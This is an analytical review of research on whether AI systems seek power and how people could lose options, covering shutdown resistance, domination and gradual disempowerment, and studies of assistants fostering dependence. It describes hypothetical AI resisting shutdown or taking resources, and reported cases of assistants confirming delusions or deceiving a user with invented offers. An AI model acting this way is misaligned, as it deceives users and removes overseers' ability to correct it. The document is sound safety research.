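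Gallow doesn't think a bias towards having more choices later amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. If an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would be irrational. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options for the agent by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

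Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent has one less reason to stop people from correcting it.

Gallow's results depend on how he spreads probabilities over possible desires. In an online reply to critics, he said that this was the place to object and asked which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone predicting behaviour from ignorance alone, but developers know something about training, which could make power-seeking more or less likely than a random draw of desires would suggest. Thorstad takes some comfort from GPT-4o's refusal when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what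 an agent would do if it had the means and something to gain.

### When more power is worth having

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the idea that they would. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival is roughly like this, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which has much the same result as being destroyed. Extra money or computing power may widen the range in every direction. In that case, practically any agent with preferences would choose the extra resources and take at least a small risk to get them.

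But most real choices gain some options and lose others, as when Ruth lost the cottage and got a bus pass. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each. The table shows how well two agents would do on average in each situation, if they value good outcomes at 1 and bad ones at 0.

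| What the agent wants | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good and one is bad | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is good and three are bad | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't predict which situation an agent will choose without knowing which kind it is likely to be. Tarsney proves that, because of cases like this, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

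Power is a better predictor of an agent's choices when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. In our example, suppose that going right still carries a penalty of 0.5 but leads to 999 final states instead of three. Going right is then best in about half of all cases, up from 27 per cent. But if going left also offered a choice of three states, going right would be best in only about one case in eight, because an agent that can do well without great power has much less reason to accept a penalty for it.

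Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking it usually carries great risks. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he points out that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

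### Three ways people could lose power

Even if AI agents gained a great deal of power, people wouldn't necessarily lose any. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that inferring such a loss confuses two senses of "power". Having power *over* someone can disempower them, but instrumental convergence is about power *to* do things, which one person can gain without taking it from another. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do more, and the patients she cures can do more too. Bales therefore looks for further reasons why people might lose power, and distinguishes three forms the loss could take.

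Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the players accept that power and benefit from it. Bales thinks very powerful AI systems would probably be able to dominate people. Republicans would object to that ability alone, but Bales mainly asks whether the systems would use it. AI systems might control people in order to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires AI that is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their work or to fear from their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone", and it may not exist.

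Domination is also more likely if force works better than trade, but force might provoke people into trying to shut the system down, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, possibly because they place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

Incapacitation means losing the capacity to build a good life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships. An AI system could cause this without controlling anyone, by taking the resources people need, so it doesn't have to be in the Goldilocks zone. But a system with modest goals needs only modest resources. Bales thinks incapacitation is much more likely if an AI system's goals cover long periods and large scales. For example, a system that has to advise on one share trade in the next minute has little use for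 the world's resources, but one that tries to make as much money as possible forever could always use more. Bales also notes that a very large number of modest systems could strip an area of resources, as locusts do.

Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that it has no influence over how civilisation develops. Bales describes a future in which people control most of Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. Ruth might still have her garden and her friends, and make every decision about her own affairs. The loss would barely show if we measured each person's empowerment separately, just as abolishing an election would reduce each voter's empowerment by only a tiny fraction of a bit. Disenfranchisement, too, is most likely if some AI systems have very broad goals.

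Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become far more capable than people, have very broad goals and seek power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He also expects people to act to reduce the risk. More capable systems would strengthen only part of the case, because a very capable system can still have goals that are easy to satisfy.

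### When both people and AI can gain options

Tarsney gives an example in which everyone has absolute power at once. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they will accept any topping another suggests, so each can bring about any possible order. But if two of them want different toppings and neither will give way, one can have the power to decide only if the other cannot prevent it.

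When an AI agent acquires resources, the effect on people depends on whether it takes from a fixed supply or adds to it. Suppose a town has 10 megawatts of electricity and its residents use 6. If the agent takes 5, the residents have to cut back. If it takes 3, nobody notices, but the residents have lost the option of using more than 7. Their position is like Ruth's after the system signed away her cottage, except that a growing town may well need the electricity later. If the agent builds a 5-megawatt plant and uses only 3 megawatts, both it and the residents have more options than before. Knowledge is easier to share than electricity, because people can use what an agent discovers without taking it away from the agent.

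Shutdown is the clearest case of conflict. If an agent can keep running no matter what people decide, they don't have the option of stopping it, even when resources are plentiful. Thorstad points out that resisting shutdown doesn't imply wanting to disempower humanity, so the theorem is a poor argument for expecting catastrophe. But the option to switch off an AI system is valuable in itself, especially while people are still learning how the system behaves. The theorem gives some reason to expect that a far-sighted agent would try to take away that option if its goals are anything like a random draw and resisting doesn't set back those goals too much.

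When an agent gains power, developers therefore have a reason to look more closely, but the gain doesn't prove that anyone has lost anything. People could also lose options even if no AI system sought power. The use of AI in more and more areas might make the world too complex for people to understand or shape, a possibility that Bales sets aside.

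## How human options could shrink without any AI seeking power

An AI assistant that always does what people intend can still reduce their options, because it can influence what they intend. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) call an AI system "intent-aligned" if it picks the action it predicts a person would approve of, given what that person is trying to do. They argue that such a system would tend to reduce people's options even if it never lied, forced anyone or sought power for itself.

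The argument rests on two premises. One is that advice, habit and surroundings shape people's intentions, so an assistant that advises someone every day will gradually change what she wants. The other is that a person with a few predictable wants is easier to satisfy than one with many difficult ones. A system that learns from approval therefore gets more of it if people's wants become fewer and more predictable. People may not object to this change, since they can feel in control of a choice when they aren't.

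Mitelut and colleagues illustrated this with simulations in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four options. In the simplest simulation, the first option always gives 1 point. The others give 4 points a quarter of the time, 10 points a tenth of the time, or 100 points one time in a hundred, so all four are worth 1 point on average. The person picks at random while an AI system watches and estimates each option's value, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. A single win on the 100-point option can raise its estimate from 0 to 10, and the estimate then takes 22 losses in a row to fall below 1. Because the estimates follow recent luck, the system rated the 10-point option best 31 per cent of the time and the 100-point option best 18 per cent of the time, although the person had no preference.

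In the next simulation, the value the person placed on each option drifted at random, as tastes might, and all four options mostly stayed in use. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI system that recommended whichever option it estimated she valued most and made that option slightly more valuable to her. Each nudge was a 200th of the size of the random influences, yet she ended up choosing one option nearly all the time. A system given only her original values had a weaker effect but still narrowed her choices.

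Such small nudges can matter because they add up, while random influences largely cancel out. If each random influence moves a value up or down by 1, then 10,000 of them will typically move it by about 100. Nudges of 0.005 that always favour the same option add 50 over the same period. But the nudges keep adding up only if nothing pulls the person's tastes back. If boredom undoes 1 per cent of the accumulated change at each step, the nudges can never add more than 0.5, while the random influences still typically move the value by about 7. The system would then hardly affect what the person chose. Learning how strongly people's tastes are pulled back requires evidence about people, because a simulation that assumes tastes drift freely can't show it.

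The simulated person could still pick any of the four options. If each reliably has its own result, her empowerment stays at 2 bits, and only her effective empowerment falls towards zero. The loss is more serious when options depend on other people using them. If AI assistants gradually steer Ruth's neighbours from bridge to choir, the bridge club will close, and Ruth won't be able to play bridge even if her tastes never changed.

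### Protecting options separately

One might reply that an intent-aligned system would already avoid all this, since most people intend to keep their options. Mitelut and colleagues think that leaving this implicit isn't enough, because the system learns from people's approval and people don't reliably notice what they have lost. They want designers to reward a system separately for preserving the goals open to a person. Each goal gets a value that reflects both how much it would add to her wellbeing and how able she is to reach it. To stop a large gain on one goal from making up for the loss of another, they propose the score

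sum over her goals of (penalty factor × new value of the goal)

where the factor is 1 for a goal whose value has held steady or risen, and some other number for a goal whose value has fallen.

Multiplying a goal's reduced value by a penalty factor doesn't work when the goal disappears. Suppose choir and gardening are each worth 10 to Ruth, and an action would raise gardening to 25 but end choir. Choir's new value is 0, and 0 times any factor is still 0, so the action scores 25, compared with 20 for leaving things alone. With a factor of −1, an action that raised gardening to 25 but left choir worth 4 would score only 25 − 4 = 21, so the system would score higher by ending choir than by reducing its value. Designers could avoid this by penalising the amount lost instead. If the system subtracted an extra 2 points for each point lost, ending choir would score 25 − 20 = 5.

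Deciding who should do the scoring is harder. Mitelut and colleagues argue that AI systems must increasingly do it, because people won't be able to foresee the effects of very complex actions. Ruth would then rely on a system to report whether it was taking away her freedom. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting by checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would protect far fewer than all the goals Ruth might have, but other people could read the list and argue about it.

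### Deciding what to want

An assistant may have even more influence over someone who doesn't yet know what she wants. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) discusses large and often irreversible choices, such as which career to pursue. Ji borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between three ways of entering a new life. People opt when they face the choice as their own, convert when something coerces them into a new outlook, and drift when circumstances carry them along. In an "illusion of opting", a person seems to make a meaningful choice but has lost some of her ability to understand it, question it or make it her own.

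One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems, falsely claimed to be negotiating a 100,000-yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent it had invented. Another example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler work that new graduates used to do.

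Institutions can shape choices before anyone makes them. A welfare office may use a model that treats need as a predicted cost, and an employer may use one that treats merit as a score. Whoever picks these measures helps to decide which futures are open to people. Ji points out that the illusion of choice can arise even when people have plenty of options, so any measure that counts options would miss it. A person choosing among twenty courses that a system has ranked may never learn that the ranking left out the one she would have loved, and she can't choose that course if she doesn't know it exists.

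The two cases don't support the idea equally well. The guard was deceived, and we don't need a new theory to condemn deception. The student's situation is an old one, since parents and teachers have always made some careers look better than others, and have often been wrong about where the jobs would be. To show that AI narrowed her choices, we would need to know what she would have considered without it. A chatbot might instead have told her about careers that nobody in her family had heard of. Ji is especially worried about disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted guides and less room to recover from a bad choice. This makes bad guidance most harmful to them, but it may also mean they would benefit most from good guidance.

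### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from individual choices to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because they can't run without human participation. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken, and competition pushes firms and countries to replace people even when they would rather keep them involved.

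Their economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and most customers get that money by working. About 60 per cent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI replaced most labour, ordinary people would have much less to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, and producers would have less reason to make what those people want.

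In culture, the harm an idea could do has so far been limited because ideas needed people to spread them, and a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on more and more of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without many healthy human believers.

States have needed people to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives off oil or other rents and so has less need to please its citizens. The comparison has some merit, but citizens don't always lose their influence in this way. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, though its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. Ruth has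 a pension and a vote though she no longer works. People can keep some influence after institutions stop needing their labour, at least while those institutions still need the labour of many other people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another, because a remedy in one can create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state instead of wages, at a time when the state no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they see. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how individual reliance on AI could contribute to the process, if human-AI teams whose work no longer reflected their human members' values outcompeted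 people working without AI.

### Losing influence while getting richer

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people today direct 90 per cent of an economy that produces 100 units, and later direct 10 per cent of one that produces 1,800. They have 180 units to spend instead of 90, but they no longer direct most of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. Relative loss can lead to absolute loss if people and AI systems compete for the same things. If people's income doubles but the prices of land and electricity triple, they can afford a third less of both.

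Relative loss is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and counting each person's options could miss it in the same way. Ruth and her neighbours have twice the money, so each can do more than before, but together they have less say over what kind of society they live in.

Chin and colleagues describe this loss more precisely by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. The man in Locke's locked room wants to stay and does stay, but he has no control over whether he stays, because that is a foregone conclusion. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control we mean and at what level, since Ruth may be in control of her evenings even though her town has lost control of its future.

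On this account, control requires four things. A town council that wants cleaner air must be able to set that goal and change it later. It needs a working loop of measuring the air, deciding what to do and acting. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and its departments must not work against each other. AI could undermine any of these. The council might stop discussing goals and approve whatever an AI system proposes, or be unable to check the system's measurements. Factories might use AI to get round each new rule faster than the council can write the next one. The transport department's system might cut costs by putting the oldest buses on the busiest roads, which would work against the council's goal of cleaner air.

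Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. In the example, nobody has to be in charge of the air. So keeping AI systems obedient would not be enough to keep people in control.

### Whether the process would meet resistance

The premise about labour is the easiest to check. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, report that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. So AI may be closing off some ways into a career, but most people's labour is still in demand.

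That is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than it looks. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise while AI does part of the work and collapse only shortly before it can do everything. High employment today fits both that path and a future in which people keep finding new work, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, AI's share, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A long fall in labour's share would support their premise much better than a rise in youth unemployment, which can have many causes.

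Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens disempowerment, and say little about feedback that would slow it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He expects people to react, perhaps violently, to what they believe AI will do, well before it happens.

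He is right that a society sliding into powerlessness without a major conflict would be surprising. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why resistance might fail. Strikes work because employers need workers, and uprisings work partly because soldiers may refuse to shoot. If AI removes the need for workers and soldiers, people lose their influence and their means of defending it at the same time.

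Suppose people's influence starts at 100 and AI reduces it by 10 points a year. If resistance restores a fifth of the points lost so far each year, the decline stops at 50, where a fifth of the 50 lost points offsets the yearly loss of 10. But if resistance also weakens as influence falls, so that people with half their influence left can resist only half as strongly, they can never win back more than 5 points a year, and their influence falls to zero. If their resistance were two and a half times as strong to begin with, the decline would stop at about 72. So resistance can succeed even when it depends on the influence people are losing, but it has to be strong early on.

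Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about numbers like these, which nobody has measured. Two other papers try to specify the mechanism. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns the central loop of Kulveit and colleagues' argument into an explicit model, in which a person can lose control to a system that only gives advice. This addresses part of the criticism that the argument is vague, but a model of individuals and their advisers can't establish how unions or parliaments would respond.

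Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments that use AGI to allocate resources to whichever crisis attracts the most attention. Long-term planning loses money and staff, officials lose the skill to question the system, and the system keeps following outdated values. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people can formally contest decisions and neglected problems get a guaranteed minimum of attention. These timescales depend on assumptions about a hypothetical kind of government, so they are not a forecast. Jedlička also objects to models built around loops that reinforce each other, as Sahoo's is.

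### Many employers using one model

People can lose options even when institutions still need them, if every institution judges them the same way. Suppose 1,024 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of its applicants. The table compares ten employers that decide independently with ten that all use the same model.

| | Ten separate decisions | One shared model |
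|---|---|---|
| Average rejections per person | 5 | 5 |
| People rejected by all ten | 1 | 512 |
| People accepted by all ten | 1 | 512 |

Researchers call the shared model an "algorithmic monoculture" and the all-or-nothing result "outcome homogenisation". Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both columns, so auditing employers one at a time would show no difference.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which has applicants play online games and compares their results with those of current employees. On average, its models rejected 42 per cent of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten. If each application had independently had a 42 per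 cent chance of rejection, about 1 person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten.

Only 42 of pymetrics' 555 models served more than one employer, but all 555 drew on much the same information. Twelve of the games were used for every position, and pymetrics stored the results and reused them for 330 days. In 142 pairs of employers, the two shared at least one model, so failing one employer's screening could guarantee failing the other's.

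Bommasani and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, about as many applicants failed everywhere as would be expected if each company decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the excess comes from relying on a single vendor.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The fictional applicants in the earlier experiment were designed to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ, and separate employers may agree about who is weak. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80 per cent chance of rejection at any employer and the other half have a 20 per cent chance. The average rejection rate is 50 per cent, yet about 5 per cent of people would be rejected by ten employers in a row, even if each employer decided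 independently. To measure the vendor's contribution, we would need to know how often separately designed tests would reject the same real people.

The people who failed everywhere they applied still had other options. The vendor re-ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job, and when Bommasani and colleagues simulated people applying more widely for jobs like the ones they had chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A typical applicant had applied through pymetrics only once. The data end in 2022 and cover game-based tests, so we can't tell from them how often employers that use today's language models would reject the same people.

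The averages also understated racial disparities in some positions. Among applicants who gave their race, 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants passed overall. The ratio of these rates, 0.9, is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning level. But Bommasani and colleagues found that the ratio was significantly below 0.8 for about 11 per cent of individual positions, and that 31 per cent of Black applicants had applied for at least one of these.

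### When the number of jobs is fixed

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the example of the ten employers is misleading. If 1,023 of the 1,024 people could get jobs under separate decisions but only 512 under a shared model, there must be more jobs in the first case. With 512 jobs, 512 people go without either way, though separate models change which people. Separate models can even exclude someone whom every employer ranks second, if each employer has one job and a different favourite.

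A shared model may even increase people's options in some respects. Hedden and Raghavan describe an analysis by Peng and Garg in which every employer makes offers to all applicants above a common cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best. If all employers use the same scores, anyone above the cut-off gets an offer from every employer. With separate scores, the same number of people find work, but most of them have fewer offers to choose from.

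This objection is strong when places are limited, as they usually are in hiring, but weaker when an institution can accept everyone who passes its test. A bank that turns down one borrower doesn't necessarily lend to another instead, so ten banks with a shared test could leave many more people without any loan than ten banks with separate tests. The objection is also weaker when the model only decides whose application a person will read. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that having an application read is worth much to people who don't get the job, but they grant that an interview provides practice and that getting through the first stage can be encouraging.

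Employers may also adopt a shared model when they would collectively do better without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse two firms that can each use either their own test or a more accurate public one. Under some conditions, each firm prefers the public test whatever the other does. Yet they would hire better people on average if both used their own tests, because two independent judgements contain more information than one. Combining many tests into a single score could recover that information, but Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure this is practical.

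They also argue that a shared model need not exclude the same people year after year, because any decent model would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics system responded slowly, since someone who did badly at the games had to wait 330 days to try again. Letting people retake the games sooner would give them another chance without requiring employers to abandon the shared vendor. The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposes that firms add some randomness to their screening, so that a low score doesn't shut the same person out everywhere.

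## What studies of people using AI have found

To show that an AI system has reduced someone's options, researchers would have to compare what that person can do now with what they could do without the system. Very few studies do this. Most measure something related, such as what people believe, how free they feel or how varied their writing is, all of which can change while their options stay the same.

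The largest study so far is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. It covers 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the AI assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had a commercial reason to hope the study would find little disempowerment. Douglas and Duvenaud had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that disempowerment is a serious danger. The team published its rating instructions, but outsiders can't apply them to the same conversations because those are private.

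### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

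The researchers write that their definition concerns "outcomes, not capacities", and it doesn't depend on how many options a person has. They say even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. If the man in Locke's room knew that the door was locked and was glad to stay, he wouldn't count as disempowered. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values, so someone who relies on GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. Ruth has nothing left to decide, but she might not count as disempowered either, as long as her system acts on her values and she understands what it is doing.

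The study is still relevant to options, because a false belief can stop people from using an option they have, as when a man thinks an unlocked door is locked. People who act on false beliefs can also destroy options, for example by ending a relationship they can't later repair.

A small version of Claude screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. What someone truly values is rarely clear from a transcript, so the ratings are of "disempowerment potential", meaning that this kind of conversation could distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions. These approximate rates are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

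| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

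Severe cases are rare, but an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 a day that could severely distort someone's beliefs.

The rates are less certain than they look. More than 95 per cent of the automated ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a loose test, since a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe cases are also rare, so small errors can greatly change their measured rate. If the rater wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs. The screening step could make the rates too low, because it lost a little over 10 per cent of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

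The differences between topics are large enough that they would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate. Potential distortion was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (Anthropic's chart shows closer to 9.5 per cent) and in about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, which came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations.

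In the relationship cases, people often asked Claude what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote complete messages for them, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Others asked whether their partner was manipulative and got a confident verdict. Anthropic emphasises that users asked for this help and usually accepted it without argument, so Claude wasn't overriding anyone.

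The researchers also found signs of distorted beliefs taking hold in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Others came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some of them ended relationships or moved house. Most of this second group expressed no regret. Many people who regret following advice never return to tell the assistant, so the true rates may be higher.

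In about 1 conversation in 2,500, the user seemed unable to function without Claude, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. These users come closest to losing options, though the researchers treat them only as being at greater risk. They still have the ordinary options of daily life but have trouble using them without help. The researchers saw each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone over time, so they can't tell whether Claude weakened these users' ability to decide or people who already found decisions hard were drawn to Claude. The study is therefore good evidence of a risk that people will become less able to use their options. It also includes some apparent cases of people destroying options by acting on false beliefs, but it doesn't measure how many options anyone lost.

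### A rising trend and approving users

Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

The rise began soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the releases alone probably don't explain it. People also talked more about high-risk topics such as relationships, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

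Better models could by themselves raise the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering. Suppose the share is 5 per cent, or 50 of every 1,000. If 300 of the other conversations are complaints about failed tasks, and a better model eliminates those complaints, the share rises to 50 in 700, or about 7 per cent, even though people rely on Claude no more than before.

Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but it stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval would therefore be a poor warning signal, since the people most misled are among the least likely to complain. However, we don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

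Approval matters because developers often train a "preference model" to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, calls positive human feedback a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour, partly because it can teach models to flatter users.

*Who's in Charge?* tested whether a preference model would reward disempowering answers. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user invited such an answer, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples of them. If the model rewarded disempowering answers, their share of the selected answers should have risen as the samples grew, and if it penalised them, the share should have fallen.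 The share changed little in either direction.

This result is more reassuring than the thumbs-up data because it suggests that training on that model wouldn't push an assistant strongly towards disempowering people. But the training also wouldn't correct an assistant that already did so. The prompts were artificial, and the researchers found that the AI grader sometimes gave different grades to answers that seemed equivalent.

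### How assistants respond when people hand over decisions

Some research tests the assistants instead of studying their users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 25 models on six kinds of behaviour they think support human agency. One AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, and another marked each answer out of ten, taking off points for specific faults.

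| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something the assistant needs to know | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares about something odd, such as palindromes, more than money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
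| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33% |

Scores varied widely between models. On clarifying questions, four of the newest models scored between 62 and 81 per cent, while 12 older ones scored below 10. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored 12 to 24. Anthropic's models did best overall and were the most likely to leave important decisions to the user, but they were the worst at respecting unusual values. A model's general ability didn't reliably predict its score. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave quite differently.

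Two of the behaviours are closely related to whether people can use the options they have. An assistant that corrects a false belief may reveal an option someone didn't know about, and one that encourages learning may help someone use an option they lacked the skill for. Sturgeon and colleagues connect encouraging learning to empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it. When a student asked not to be told the solution, the assistant typically explained the steps and then gave the solution anyway.

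Other parts of the test fit less well with the idea of keeping options open. Someone who asks an assistant to choose between two jobs can ignore its answer and still take either one. If the assistant refuses to choose, she has one option fewer, because she can't get its decision. Refusing to act as a companion also removes an option from someone who wants one. Refusing may still be better for these people, but only if they might otherwise become dependent or stop making decisions for themselves, and the benchmark doesn't test whether they do. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the scores as a target or a league table. Since no real users took part, the results can't show that anyone lost an option and are only indirect evidence of a risk.

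### Fewer options with little loss of felt freedom

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) took options away from people. They asked 274 participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos, each ending with the drone in trouble, for example from strong winds or a low battery. Six possible actions then appeared, such as flying higher or landing at once, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one.

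The experimenters divided the participants into four groups. One group could choose from all six actions. For the other three, a supposed AI system greyed out some of the actions, leaving four, two or one. The action that would save the drone remained available in every round except the last, when every action led to a crash.

People with only one available action felt significantly less autonomous than people in any other group. The gap was small after the first video but grew. After the fifth, the one-action group rated their autonomy at about 4.1 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for people with two actions, 4.8 for people with four and 5.1 for people with all six. The three groups with some choice did not differ significantly, so cutting the actions from six to two had no detectable effect on how free people felt.

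People with one action also found the work less meaningful than those with two or six. They saved the drone most often, but only because the experimenters had left them only the right action. A real system would sometimes grey out the right action. Among people with a choice, those who felt more autonomous made better decisions, though this may be because saving the drone made them feel more autonomous.

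The experimenters did remove options, but only wrong answers. Someone who wants to save a drone has little reason to miss a button that would crash it, just as Sen's car buyer has little reason to want the car with the defective gearbox. We can't conclude that people would feel equally free if a system removed four of the six careers they were considering. People might also be less likely to notice missing options in ordinary life, because the greyed-out buttons stayed on the screen in the experiment, while a system like Ruth's could leave options out entirely.

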